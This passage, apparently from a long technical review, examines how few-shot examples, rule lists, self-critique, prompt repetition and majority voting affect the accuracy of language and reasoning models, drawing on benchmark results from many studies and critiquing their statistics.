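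Zhang and colleagues suspect that the examples do harm because they are long. When they replaced full solutions with short written lessons drawn from the model's attempts, Ministral scored at least 87.4%. But length can't be the whole explanation, since Mathstral lost as much from one example as from sixteen. *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in three small models that process images and text, where the first example caused 86–100% of the total loss. In two other models, the loss grew gradually as their outputs became malformed. Examples probably do harm in several ways, and how much each one matters differs between models.

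### What would refute the account

The guidance-distraction account is hard to refute if researchers attribute every gain in accuracy to guidance and every loss to distraction. They could test it by first measuring how much guidance a model needs, for example by counting how often it writes complete steps when given only the problem. If the account is right, worked examples will not raise accuracy for a model that nearly always writes complete steps, as long as the prompt already explains the task and format and the program reads the answers correctly.

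If a reasoning model with its thinking switched on reliably improved under those conditions, that would be strong evidence against the account. Comparing human-written solutions with the model's own solutions to the same problems, matched for length, would test the claim about style. If both reduced the model's performance equally, adapting to someone else's style could not be the cause.

The evidence on the first prediction is mixed. On a hard set of logic problems, Qiu and colleagues found that eight worked examples raised Qwen3.5-27B's score from 82.0% to 87.1% but lowered Gemma-4-31B's from 87.3% to 85.9%. Qwen's gain is some evidence against the account, since it is a strong recent model, but it is not decisive because the model's thinking was switched off.

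### Tests on newer commercial models

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) provides a more direct test because it includes results for OpenAI's GPT-5 at three levels of reasoning effort. The model compared two research ideas and predicted which would do better. Each prompt contained either no examples or three, chosen to cover different levels of difficulty.

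| Reasoning effort | No examples | Three examples |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 57.65% | 57.89% |
| Medium | 59.61% | 59.03% |
| High | 61.10% | 60.41% |

All the differences are under one point, so the examples had no clear effect. Raising effort from low to high without examples added 3.45 points. There was no loss like Mathstral's, but the task is very different from arithmetic, and three examples may show very little about which research ideas succeed.

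*Confidently Wrong* (2026) found a much larger drop in accuracy when GPT-5.4 had to decide whether a contract clause contained a promise not to sue. The standard prompt for this task, from a collection of legal tests called LegalBench, includes solved examples. With that prompt, GPT-5.4 got 83 of 154 clauses right, or 53.9%. With only the rule, the clause and a request to answer yes or no, it got 143 right, or 92.9%. The prompt with examples led it to answer "yes" 98.7% of the time, although "yes" was correct for only about half of the clauses.

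*TextReasoningBench* (2026), a study of text classification, found that four examples typically improved GPT-5.2's scores by only 1–3%, though by nearly 4% on a test of sarcasm. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 can both run without reasoning, so these results alone cannot establish how examples affect a model while it reasons. Ge and colleagues report large gains from examples, which need to be interpreted in light of the test settings discussed later.

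The evidence from models known to be reasoning is therefore thin: a warning from DeepSeek-AI that gives no figures, a drop in o1-preview's performance on medical questions, and almost no change for GPT-5 on one forecasting task. This is enough to reject the assumption that examples always help, but not to support a general rule that showing examples "consistently degrades" performance.

### Where examples should still help

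Examples are most likely to help when they supply something the model can't work out from the question. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a general handbook, lists new output formats, field-specific labelling schemes and ambiguous tasks as cases where prompts without examples tend to fail. For instance, a company's staff may sort complaints into "urgent" and "routine" by habits that nobody has written down. A reasoning model can think about a complaint for a long time and still sort it differently from the staff, but a few sorted complaints would show how they decide. The larger gain on sarcasm fits this idea, since people disagree about what counts as sarcastic and the examples show how the test's labellers decided.

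A written description can leave part of a task unclear. Sprague and colleagues found that adding examples rarely changed which tasks benefited from chain-of-thought prompting. The one exception was a puzzle about assigning people to teams, whose final step was complicated to describe but clear from the examples.

In its guide to reasoning models, OpenAI recommends trying a prompt without examples first, then adding a few if the output has more complex requirements. It warns that examples need to match the instructions closely, because discrepancies can produce poor results. The guide includes no measurements, but the advice is sensible given the evidence, since leaving examples out is easy to try and shortens the prompt.

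Pairs of inputs and finished outputs may be enough to convey a format or a labelling convention, because the model will write its own working. A developer who adds examples should compare the model's answers with and without them, checking both accuracy and how often the model gives each answer. In the contract test, counting the "yes" answers would have revealed the problem before anyone checked the answers against the correct labels.

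## Prescribing plans, rules and self-checks

Worked examples show a model one way to solve a problem. A prompt can also prescribe a method directly by telling the model to plan first, follow a list of rules or check its own answer.

A plan-then-solve prompt adds instructions but no new information about the problem. *Plan-and Solve Prompting* (2023) proposed it because models told to think step by step still miscalculated, skipped steps and misread questions. *Focused Chain-of-Thought* (2025) prints a full version, asking the model to understand the problem, pick out the variables and their values, devise a complete plan and carry it out, paying attention to the arithmetic. In the IBM comparison by Preet and colleagues, the method added 4.6 points without reasoning and nothing with it.

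A rule list adds restrictions, such as a ban on outside knowledge. In a self-critique loop, the model drafts an answer, criticises the draft and revises it. The loop adds the draft and the criticism to the input, but both come from the same model and can contain the same mistakes.

### Rules that helped one model and not the next

Khan (2025), in *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*, tested a rule list on three OpenAI models using GSM8K problems. Khan told the model that it was a "pure mathematical reasoning engine" and had to use only the numbers and relationships in the problem, avoid outside common sense, show all its arithmetic and put the result after "Final Answer:". Khan compared this prompt with a plain step-by-step instruction and with the bare question.

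| Model | Questions | Bare question | Step by step | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 100 | 86% | 91% | 93% |
| gpt-4o | 100 | 88% | 93% | 97% |
| gpt-5 | 100 | 97% | 99% | 97% |
| gpt-5 | 1,317 | 94.00% | 96.36% | 94.00% |

The rules beat the step-by-step instruction by four points on gpt-4o but trailed it by 2.36 points on gpt-5. Khan argues that the rules keep a weaker model from making mistakes but restrict a stronger one.

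One problem shows how a rule might prevent an error. Christina needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, because a quarter of the guests won't come. She invites 16 friends, and each bag costs $2. The 0.75 already allows for the absences, so she needs 0.75 × 16 = 12 bags and spends $24. With the step-by-step prompt, gpt-4o subtracted the absent guests twice. It reduced the 16 guests to the 12 who would come, then took 0.75 of 12 and got 9 bags and $18. With the rules, it applied "per invited guest" to all 16 and got $24.

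Khan credits the rule to use only the given numbers and relationships. This is plausible, but the share of absent guests is also a given number, so the rule does not forbid the wrong calculation.

The same rules made gpt-5 read problems too literally. In one problem, a $40 shirt is reduced by 25%, then by another 10% off the sale price. With the rules, gpt-5 calculated $30 and stopped, stating that the problem did not give the sale price as a number. In another, a lemonade stand sells 15 cups at $2 each on Monday and 20 cups "at the same price" on Tuesday. The model answered that it couldn't determine the result, since the phrase could also mean the same $30 in total. With the step-by-step prompt, it solved both problems correctly, answering $27 and $70. The ban on common sense apparently kept it from interpreting ordinary phrases that it otherwise handled correctly.

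### How strong is the evidence for a reversal?

The advantage on gpt-4o is four questions out of 100. Even if the two prompts differed on only those four, chance would produce a result this lopsided one time in eight. Khan asked each question once per prompt, so we can't tell how much the scores vary between runs.

Some of the cases are also unreliable. Khan describes four gpt-4o problems in detail, and only the gift-bag problem clearly shows the rules preventing an error. On two of the others, both prompts led to the right answer. The fourth asks for the next term of 2, 3, 5, 8, 12, and Khan marks 17 as wrong, although the gaps grow by one each time, which makes 17 correct. In a gpt-5 case about the ages of phones, the quoted working reaches 15, but Khan records the model's answer as 12.

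The full run on gpt-5 gives stronger evidence. The model made 48 errors with the step-by-step prompt and 79 with the rules, a gap that chance would rarely produce. But it also made 79 errors when given only the question, with no rules to mislead it, so the rules did no worse than adding nothing. Khan sorted errors by type only in the 100-question sample, where the rules led to three errors, so we don't know how many of the 79 errors made with the rules were over-literal answers.

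All the gpt-5 scores are 94% or higher, so a few dozen ambiguous problems or misread outputs could change the ranking. When an output contained neither the "Final Answer:" marker nor a boxed result, Khan's program took the last number in the text, so it would read "160 minutes (2 hours and 40 minutes)" as 40. This error was especially likely to affect the bare question's score because that prompt didn't specify a format.

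It is also unclear which model Khan tested. Khan gives the identifier gpt-5-preview-2024-10-01, but the public version that Preet and colleagues used is dated 2025-08-07, ten months later. Khan also doesn't report a reasoning setting. Because the prompt changed the model's role, the restrictions and the answer format at once, we cannot tell from the scores which change mattered.

A test on a chemistry model trained to reason avoids several of these problems. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) reports the effects of telling the model to commit to an answer, consider alternatives or think more. The researchers sampled eight answers for each of 5,000 reactions and repeated the test at three stages of the model's training. Without these prompts, the model scored between 29.0% and 41.3%, so it had plenty of room to improve.

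No prompt raised accuracy at any stage, and the largest drop was 1.03 points. Six of the nine comparisons showed a statistically significant loss, and four remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The result comes from one specialised model, but it supports a milder version of Khan's claim, that pushing a model away from the way it learned to reason slightly lowers its accuracy.

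### Draft, criticise, revise

Self-critique had an early setback in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which tested loops without outside feedback. The model answered a question, was told to review its answer and find problems, and then answered the question again with the review in the prompt.

| Model and test | First answer | After one round | After two rounds |
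|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonsenseQA | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonsenseQA | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% |

Earlier studies reported gains because their programs consulted the answer key and stopped the loop once the answer was right. When Huang and colleagues did the same, GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 95.5% to 97.5%. This test is unrealistic because someone who has the answer key doesn't need the model's answer.

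This study also includes the gift-bag problem. GPT-3.5 first answered $18, then corrected this to $24 after reviewing its work. On a problem about the cost of yogurt, it first gave the correct answer, $75, but changed it to a wrong one after the review. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not reliably judge whether their own reasoning was correct.

Whether revision pays also depends on how often the first answer is right. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, expresses this as a formula:

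change in accuracy = (1 − *A*) × *R* − *A* × *H*

Here *A* is the accuracy of the first answers, *R* is the share of wrong answers that revision corrects, and *H* is the share of right answers that revision makes wrong. When a model's first answers are usually right, revision can make more answers wrong than it can correct.

Zhang tested 29 open-weight models, some of them reasoning models. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, solved 79.5% of the GSM8K problems on its first attempt. Revision corrected 48.1% of its wrong answers and made 4.2% of its right answers wrong, a net gain of 6.5 points. At those rates, a model that started at 92% would have no net change, and one that started at 95% would lose about 1.6 points. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a reasoning model from Microsoft, started at 92.5%, and revision corrected 27 of its answers and made 31 wrong.

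These retests show that a reasoning model can gain from a second pass. On Corr2Cause, a test of inferring causes from correlations, Phi-4-reasoning-plus gained 7.3 points and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 distillation gained 11.2. But the gains may come from the extra thinking tokens rather than from self-criticism. In the GSM8K run, Zhang capped Phi's thinking at 1,024 tokens, and about half of its first attempts hit the cap, so a higher cap might have helped as much as a second pass.

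The wording of the review request also matters. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, Zhang tried five wordings on 11 models, and all five lowered average accuracy. A neutral request lowered it the least. More forceful requests to switch answers led models to change more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones.

Other tests of reasoning models are less encouraging. *RefineBench* (2025) had models revise their answers to 1,000 problems over five rounds, and most gained little. Reasoning models kept reworking the same aspects they had addressed in the first round. Models also struggled to identify which requirement they had missed when they couldn't see the grading checklist.

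Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Do Advanced Language Models Eliminate the Need for Prompt Engineering*, compared GPT-4o with o1-mini, a small early reasoning model, on writing one-sentence descriptions of code. Another model rated each description from 1 to 5. Asking for self-criticism raised GPT-4o's score on Java code from 4.14 to 4.42 and lowered o1-mini's from 4.23 to 3.76. The Python results followed the same pattern. On Java, o1-mini used about six times as many thinking tokens when asked for self-criticism as it did without it. Its replies also tended to include unrequested explanations, so part of the drop in its score may reflect the form of the descriptions rather than their accuracy.

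According to the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), unaided revision still has some value for explicit, checkable constraints, but less for open-ended reasoning. For example, a model can count the words in a draft even when it can't tell whether the argument is sound.

### Feedback from running the code

In programming, a test can replace the model's assessment of its own work. Wang and colleagues tried three methods in which software runs the generated code and returns the results to the model so it can repair the code. They then removed the test results and the repair rounds but kept the rest of each method's prompts. With a plain prompt, GPT-4o scored 90.4% on HumanEval and o1-mini scored 93.9%, averaged over three runs.

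| Method | GPT-4o, with test results | GPT-4o, without | o1-mini, with test results | o1-mini, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCoder | 96.3% | 87.8% | 95.1% | 89.6% |
| Self-collaboration | 90.9% | 90.2% | 95.7% | 94.1% |
| LDB | 94.5% | 91.5% | 96.3% | 94.4% |

All three methods beat the plain prompt on both models when the model saw test results. Without test results, the elaborate prompts raised scores by about a point at most, and AgentCoder's lowered them. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so differences of a point or so mean little. The experiment shows that the wording of the prompts didn't produce the gains, but it doesn't show whether they came from new information or extra attempts, because Wang and colleagues removed the test results and the repair rounds together.

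Feedback has to be accurate to help. Unitrans, a method for translating programs between languages, has the model write its own test cases first. o1-mini scored 95.4% on Java-to-Python translation with one example in the prompt and 90.8% with Unitrans. Wang and colleagues checked the generated tests by hand and found that they could misrepresent the original program.

### The same prompts on successive models

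If training replaces prompting, each new model should gain less from the same prompts. Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig (2026), in *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions*, looked for this in three pairs of older and newer models, none of them reasoning models. The models wrote Python functions for 195 tasks. Averaging the three runs gives the following changes in the number of tasks solved, compared with a plain prompt:

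| Model | Two examples | Think step by step | Right and wrong worked explanations | Reason in code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | +8.3 | −1.0 | +6.7 | −6.0 |
| GPT-4o | +2.3 | −1.7 | +7.7 | −2.7 |
| Qwen2-7B | −4.0 | −2.3 | −3.7 | +0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.7 | −1.0 | +4.7 | −1.3 |
| Mistral-7B | +7.3 | +6.7 | +4.3 | +5.3 |
| Mistral-Large | +9.3 | −3.0 | +9.7 | −3.3 |

Rudyk and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that newer GPT models gain less from prompting while Qwen models "continue to benefit substantially" from examples. The gain from two plain examples shrank from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, but the gain from right and wrong explanations grew slightly. Qwen2 did worse with examples than without them, so the Qwen models had no earlier benefit to continue. Qwen2.5 solved fewer than two extra tasks with the plain examples.

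The results differ more clearly by type of prompt. The "think step by step" and "reason in code" prompts prescribe a method but add no information about the task, and only Mistral-7B gained more than a fraction of a task from either. The prompts with examples helped every model except Qwen2. Mistral-Large is far bigger than Mistral-7B, so differences between those two may reflect size as much as generation.

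### Repeating the question

Repeating a prompt can help a model that answers immediately, even though the repetition adds no information or method. When a language model processes a token, it can use only the tokens before it. If the answer options come before the question, the model processes the options without access to the question. When the prompt is repeated, the model can use the whole first copy as it processes each token of the second.

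In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) tested repeating the prompt on seven commercial models told not to reason. Repetition significantly improved accuracy in 47 of 70 combinations of model and test, and never significantly lowered it. The gains were largest where the order of the text mattered most. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy at finding the 25th name in a list of 50 rose from 21.33% to 97.33%. Padding the prompt to the same length with full stops did not help, so the extra length did not cause the gains.

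When Leviathan and colleagues told the models to think step by step, repeating the prompt significantly improved results in 5 of 28 comparisons, worsened them in 1 and made no significant difference in 22. At their lenient threshold, chance alone would produce about three significant results in 28. They note that written reasoning often begins by restating the question, which gives the model a second copy anyway.

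These models were instructed to reason, and most had no built-in reasoning mode. The IBM comparison, which included reasoning models, found no benefit whether reasoning was on or off, and *Asking Again and Again* (2024) found no effect from repeating only the question in reading tests. The large gains therefore seem to depend on the task and the prompt's layout. Trying repetition with reasoning off still adds little compute, because it does not lengthen the answer.

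### Goals and methods

An instruction about the goal says what a good answer must achieve or contain. An instruction about the method says how to get there.

Huang and colleagues found that the benefit an earlier study had attributed to self-critique came mostly from stating the task more clearly, although they tested this on GPT-3.5. The earlier study had asked models to write sentences using 20 to 30 given concepts. Its critique prompt said that the text must include every concept, but its first prompt did not say so clearly. In a replication, self-critique raised the share of concepts covered from 53.0% to 61.1%. Stating the requirement in the first prompt raised it to 81.8% without any critique, and adding the critique then lowered it to 75.1%.

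OpenAI's *Model guidance* for GPT-5.5 recommends the same division. It advises developers to describe the expected outcome, success criteria, constraints and output format, and to leave out step-by-step process guidance "unless the exact path matters". For a customer-service system, OpenAI recommends telling the model to decide eligibility from the policy and account data, complete any permitted action before replying, and ask for the smallest missing detail if evidence is lacking. It advises against telling the model to inspect A, then B, then compare every field, then think through all possible exceptions. OpenAI warns that detailed processes carried over from older prompts can narrow the model's search or make its answers mechanical.

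OpenAI advises reserving words like "always" and "never" for true invariants, such as safety rules and required output fields, and using decision rules for matters of judgement. It also describes GPT-5.5 as interpreting prompts literally and thoroughly, which makes a careless prohibition risky. Khan's ban on common sense, for example, was not meant to make the model question what "the same price" means.

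OpenAI recommends that models use tools to check their work. A coding model should run the relevant tests, and a model that produces a visual design should render and inspect it. This fits the results of Wang and colleagues, in which test results helped and self-criticism alone did not help o1-mini. OpenAI publishes no measurements with the guidance, so a developer moving an old prompt to a reasoning model should compare results with and without the method instructions. If a regulator requires a fixed order of checks, that order is part of the goal and should stay in the prompt.

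## Sampling several answers and taking a vote

Plans, rules and self-checks are meant to improve a single chain of reasoning. Self-consistency instead keeps the prompt unchanged, samples several chains and takes a vote on their final answers. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method to replace greedy decoding, which uses a temperature of 0 and so gives only one chain per question.

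The program first sends the model a chain-of-thought prompt and samples *m* complete outputs, with enough randomness for the reasoning to differ. It then extracts the final answer from each output and sets the reasoning aside. Finally it counts votes:

chosen answer = the *a* that maximises Σ 1(*a*ᵢ = *a*), summed over *i* = 1, …, *m*

Here *a*ᵢ is the answer in output *i*, and 1(…) equals 1 when the two answers match and 0 when they don't. The method relies on correct chains of reasoning reaching the same answer by different routes, while mistaken chains reach many different answers.

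Voting over 40 sampled answers per question raised PaLM-540B's score on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%. The gain on CommonsenseQA was much smaller, from 79.0% to 80.7%. All the models in the study predate reasoning training.

*Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (Mehta, 2026) gives one example of a vote that works and one that fails. In the first, Natalia sells 48 clips in April and half as many in May, for a total of 72. Five chains give 72, 72, 62, 72 and 72, so the vote discards the one addition error. In the second, Weng earns $12 an hour and babysits for 50 minutes, which comes to $10. Five chains give 10, 12, 12, 12 and 10, so the vote returns $12, although a single-chain run had given the correct answer.

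### What a vote converges on

As the number of samples grows, the vote settles on the answer the model gives most often to that question, whether or not it is correct. Suppose a question has only two possible answers and each chain is independently right with probability *p*. A vote among three chains is right if at least two of them are, which has probability *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*). For *p* = 0.6 that is 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648.

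| Votes | Chance of a right result, *p* = 0.6 | Chance of a right result, *p* = 0.4 | Score on a test made half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.400 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.648 | 0.352 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.683 | 0.317 | 50% |
| 25 | 0.846 | 0.154 | 50% |

On the mixed test, voting changes the result on many questions, but the gains and losses cancel out in the average score. An evaluator who looked only at the average would conclude that voting does nothing.

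With more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes. If each chain has a 0.4 chance of giving the right answer and a 0.1 chance of giving each of six wrong ones, a vote among three chains raises the chance of a right result from 0.40 to 0.47, with ties broken at random. If all the wrong chains give the same answer, the vote lowers that chance to 0.35. Sampling more chains cannot remove such correlated errors, because every chain comes from the same model and can repeat the same misconception.

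A very large vote raises accuracy from *p* to 1 on questions where the right answer is the most frequent one, a gain of 1 − *p*, and lowers it from *p* to 0 on all other questions, a loss of *p*. The change in the test score is the average of these gains and losses across all questions.

Suppose a reasoning model takes a 100-question test and always gets the same 80 questions right. On ten others it is right 60% of the time, and on the last ten it is right 20% of the time and otherwise gives one particular wrong answer. A single chain scores 88% on average. A large vote scores 90%, because it gains four questions in the second group, loses two in the third, and changes nothing on the first 80. Voting therefore helps a reasoning model only if its answers still vary on some questions where its most frequent answer is right.

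### How reasoning training changes the variation

Training a model by reward makes successful solutions more probable, so its answers should vary less. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found this in two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Their answers became less varied even on questions they had never solved during training. A model learns nothing directly from such questions, so the loss of variety must have spread from the questions it did solve.

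On an easy test, this can leave almost nothing to gain from voting. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) tested voting with 16 samples per problem on GSM8K. Voting raised the score of a model trained to think by 0.4 points, compared with 24 points for the base model. But reinforcement learning does not always remove the gain from voting. Variants trained with reinforcement learning alone gained 22 to 26 points. They got only 49–61% of the problems right with one sample, but had at least one right answer among 16 samples on 94–97% of them.

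In a comparison on algebra problems, two of the models scored about 49% with one sample, but voting added 15 points for the model whose correct solutions were twice as varied and 7 points for the other. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, voting lowered every model's score because the sampled answers agreed on the misconception.

*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) compares the same model with and without a reasoning chain, at two sizes, keeping everything else fixed. Going from one sample to eight appeared to help three times as much without reasoning. Reasoning concentrates the remaining errors on fewer wrong answers, which makes them harder to outvote. But it also makes the model wrong less often, so the variety of answers decides the vote on 2.7 times fewer problems. The smaller gain from voting therefore partly reflects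 an improvement in the single chain.

### Votes over reasoning models

Voting still improved the scores of early reasoning models on hard mathematics. On AIME 2024, OpenAI measured a gain of about nine points for o1, and DeepSeek-AI reported that voting raised DeepSeek-R1-Zero's score from 77.9% to 86.7%.

Newer open-weight reasoning models show the same pattern. In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) measured plain voting as a baseline for their own method. They drew votes from a pool of 128 answers per question, or 64 for Ministral. The table shows accuracy with one chain and the accuracy at which plain voting levelled off, on three mathematics competitions and a set of olympiad-style science problems.

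| Test | gpt-oss-120b | Nemotron3-30B | Ministral3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 78.9% → 90.0% | 90.2% → 96.7% | 34.5% → 57.6% |
| HMMT February 2026 | 58.9% → 76.0% | 70.8% → 81.0% | 27.0% → 46.3% |
| Brumo 2025 | 71.3% → 83.3% | 81.6% → 93.2% | 42.1% → 69.8% |
| FrontierScience-Olympiad | 33.8% → 50.0% | 29.5% → 49.3% | 9.1% → 14.2% |

Voting helped in all twelve cases, by 5 to 28 points. AIME 2025 has only 30 questions, so gpt-oss-120b gained only about three correct answers there, but chance is unlikely to explain gains this consistent across models and tests. All of these models are much smaller than the commercial flagships, and a flagship that already solves nearly every problem in a competition has less to gain.

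Most of the benefit comes from the first samples. On the science problems, gpt-oss-120b needed about 45,000 tokens per question for three quarters of the gain and 2.5 million for 99% of it. A program can save tokens by stopping as soon as the answers agree. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) cites one such method that used up to 7.9 times fewer samples and lost less than 0.1% in accuracy. The paper concludes that one sample is enough for most problems for a model that solves 98% of MATH-500 in one pass.

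Voting can raise average accuracy while lowering accuracy on most of the hard questions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) compared one sample with a vote over 64 and found that, for small models, the vote lowered accuracy on most hard science problems. The averages in the table can still rise because a question with *p* = 0.1 loses at most 0.1, while one with *p* = 0.6 can gain 0.4. The study also looked for a way to identify, with little compute, which problems to leave out of the vote. The model's uncertainty about individual tokens didn't identify them, and neither did agreement among a few samples, since a model with a firm misconception also gives consistent answers.

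### Counting help and harm separately

Voting has the same accounting as self-revision, in which some wrong answers become right and some right answers become wrong. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, counted both for votes over five samples, compared with one greedy answer:

accuracy of the vote = accuracy of the greedy answer + share helped − share harmed

They tested two very small models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Gemma-3-1B, each at normal precision and in a compressed 4-bit version. These are four of the eight combinations:

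| Model and test | Greedy answer | Vote of five | Helped | Harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, GSM8K | 37.5% | 44.5% | 11.0% | 4.0% |
| Gemma, MATH-500 | 22.5% | 28.0% | 9.0% | 3.5% |
| Qwen, GSM8K | 39.0% | 40.5% | 12.0% | 10.5% |
| Qwen 4-bit, MATH-500 | 12.5% | 9.5% | 4.0% | 7.0% |

Voting raised Qwen's GSM8K score by only 1.5 points, but it changed the answers to more than a fifth of the questions. In 80–90% of the cases where voting hurt, the winning answer had at most two of the five votes. In 42–67% of them, the right answer was among the five but lost. Some of these losses must be bad luck that a larger vote would correct, and in others the model really does give the wrong answer more often than the right one, but five samples are too few to distinguish the two.

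The one loss in the table is weak evidence that voting lowers accuracy. Each combination was tested on 200 questions with one random seed. In the combination with the loss, voting helped on 8 questions and hurt on 14, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven 29% of the time. Yang and colleagues did not test reasoning models, but they expect less harm in small models trained on a reasoning model's output. Their method of counting should work for larger models, even if the rates differ.

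Mehta did test recent commercial models, on 100 GSM8K problems with a plain step-by-step prompt:

| Model | One sample | Five votes | Twenty votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78.0% | 90.0% | 86.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.0% | 74.3% | 74.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.0% | 86.0% | 83.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 98.0% | 99.0% | 98.0% |

The data do not support Mehta's conclusion that voting suits GPT-5.2 and harms Claude, which Mehta says "overthinks" easy problems. Of the eight comparisons between voting and a single sample, only GPT-5.2's gain at five votes is statistically significant (*p* = 0.031), and it would not remain so after correction for eight tests. Claude's loss is well within the range expected by chance.

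The single-sample scores are also implausibly low. Qwen2.5-7B, a far weaker model, scored 88.6% on GSM8K in the tests by Pushkin and colleagues. Mehta capped each output at 1,024 tokens, and the program took the last number in the text when it found no marked answer, so many correct solutions may have been cut off or misread. If so, a vote would be correcting measurement errors. Claude's score of 74.3% is also impossible for 100 questions marked right or wrong, which suggests that some results are missing.

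The study mainly tested whether voting makes the written reasoning more faithful, meaning closer to what produced the answer. Mehta asked each model for the answer alone and counted a chain of reasoning as faithful if it ended in a different answer. Claude's faithfulness score rose from 0.27 with one sample to 0.89 with five, then fell to 0.66 with twenty. But the score is an average over individual chains, and the program draws each chain the same way regardless of the number of samples, so the expected score should not change. Swings this large point to a fault in the measurement and are not evidence about how voting affects reasoning.

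### Giving some votes more weight

A right answer can be present among the samples and still lose. Weighted voting tries to recover it by giving more influence to the chains that look more reliable:

chosen answer = the *a* that maximises Σ *w*ᵢ 1(*a*ᵢ = *a*)

where *w*ᵢ is the weight of chain *i*. Plain voting sets every weight to 1.

Weighting votes by the model's own confidence has a poor record. In the 2022 study, Wang and colleagues weighted each PaLM answer by the probability the model gave its text, adjusted for length. This scored 74.1% on GSM8K, against 74.4% for the plain vote, because the model gave nearly the same probability to all its chains of reasoning. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* tested seven confidence-based methods on eight models and five benchmarks. None of the 280 comparisons showed a significant improvement over plain voting.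 Correcting for that many comparisons can hide small gains, but a large, general benefit would have shown up.

Some reported gains amount to only a few questions. Sharma and Chopra (2025), in *The Sequential Edge*, gave more weight to chains in which the model was more confident of each token. This beat the plain vote in all six of their tests with parallel chains. In the four AIME tests, each gain was 3.3 or 3.4 points, or one question out of 30. In the two tests on GPQA-Diamond, a science benchmark, the gains were one and three questions out of 198.

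Iwase and colleagues use a different signal, prefix consistency. They cut each chain after three quarters of its tokens, have the model write a new ending, and check whether it reaches the same answer. On the science problems, gpt-oss-120b reproduced a right answer 66.0% of the time and a wrong one 22.3% of the time. An answer that appears in both endings gets a full vote, while one that appears in only one gets as little as an eighth of a vote.

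The case with two possible answers shows why this can rescue a minority answer. If the two endings disagree, each answer gets the same partial vote and they cancel. Only the chains that reproduce their answer matter, so in a large vote the right answer wins when

*p* × *r*ᶜ > (1 − *p*) × *r*ʷ

Here *r*ᶜ and *r*ʷ are the rates at which right and wrong answers come back. With the rates above and *p* = 0.4, the left side is 0.264 and the right side is 0.134, so the weighted vote converges on the right answer where a plain vote would converge on the wrong one. Weighting lowers the threshold for *p* from 50% to about 25%. This example illustrates the mechanism but does not predict a score, because real questions have more than two possible answers.

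Across five reasoning models and four tests, the method matched a large plain vote with a median of 4.6 times fewer tokens, including those for the rewritten endings. It did worse than plain voting for Nemotron3-30B on AIME 2025, where a single chain already scored 90.2%. It also requires cutting a chain and restarting it, which rules out models that hide their thinking tokens.

Length is easier to obtain, since a user can often read the number of thinking tokens from the bill. Longer chains are wrong more often, perhaps because a model that is stuck keeps writing. Parascandolo, Sangineto and colleagues (2026), in *Frustratingly Easy Majority Voting Using Length Conditioning*, start with the weight

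*w* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^*l*)

where *l* is the chain's length in standard deviations above the average. A chain one standard deviation shorter than average gets a weight of 0.73 and one equally far above it gets 0.27. The program then adjusts the curve as it works through the test, treating each question's majority answer as if it were correct.

With four chains per question, three reasoning models averaged 64.5% with greedy decoding, 71.8% with a plain vote and 73.7% with the length-weighted vote. Plain voting therefore accounts for 7.3 of the 9.2 points gained. The effect of length weighting varies a lot between tests. On the second half of AIME 2025, which has 15 questions, Phi-4-reasoning-plus scored 93.3% with a plain vote and 79.4% with length weighting. In another comparison, with 16 chains, length weighting scored 1.8 points higher than a plain vote, but Parascandolo and colleagues took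 the plain-vote scores from an earlier paper, so part of the gain could come from differences between the two sets of runs.

A developer who has questions with known answers can use them to train a small program to learn the weights. In *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking*, Marina, Moskovskiy and colleagues (2026) trained one on features such as an answer's share of the votes and how similar the reasoning behind it was. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, often about obscure subjects, it did better with 18 samples than plain voting with 99. Its advantage was smaller on MATH-500. The main tests used Llama-3.1-8B, a non-reasoning model.

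### Several chains or one that continues

A developer with a fixed number of tokens could also use them for one chain that keeps revising its work. Sharma and Chopra compared the two options under equal token limits. In the parallel condition, a model wrote three, six or nine separate chains of up to 4,096 tokens each, and the program took a vote. In the sequential condition, the model wrote the same number of steps, each with the same limit. Each step could use everything before it and began with a prompt such as "Wait, continue your analysis". The program combined the answers from all the steps.

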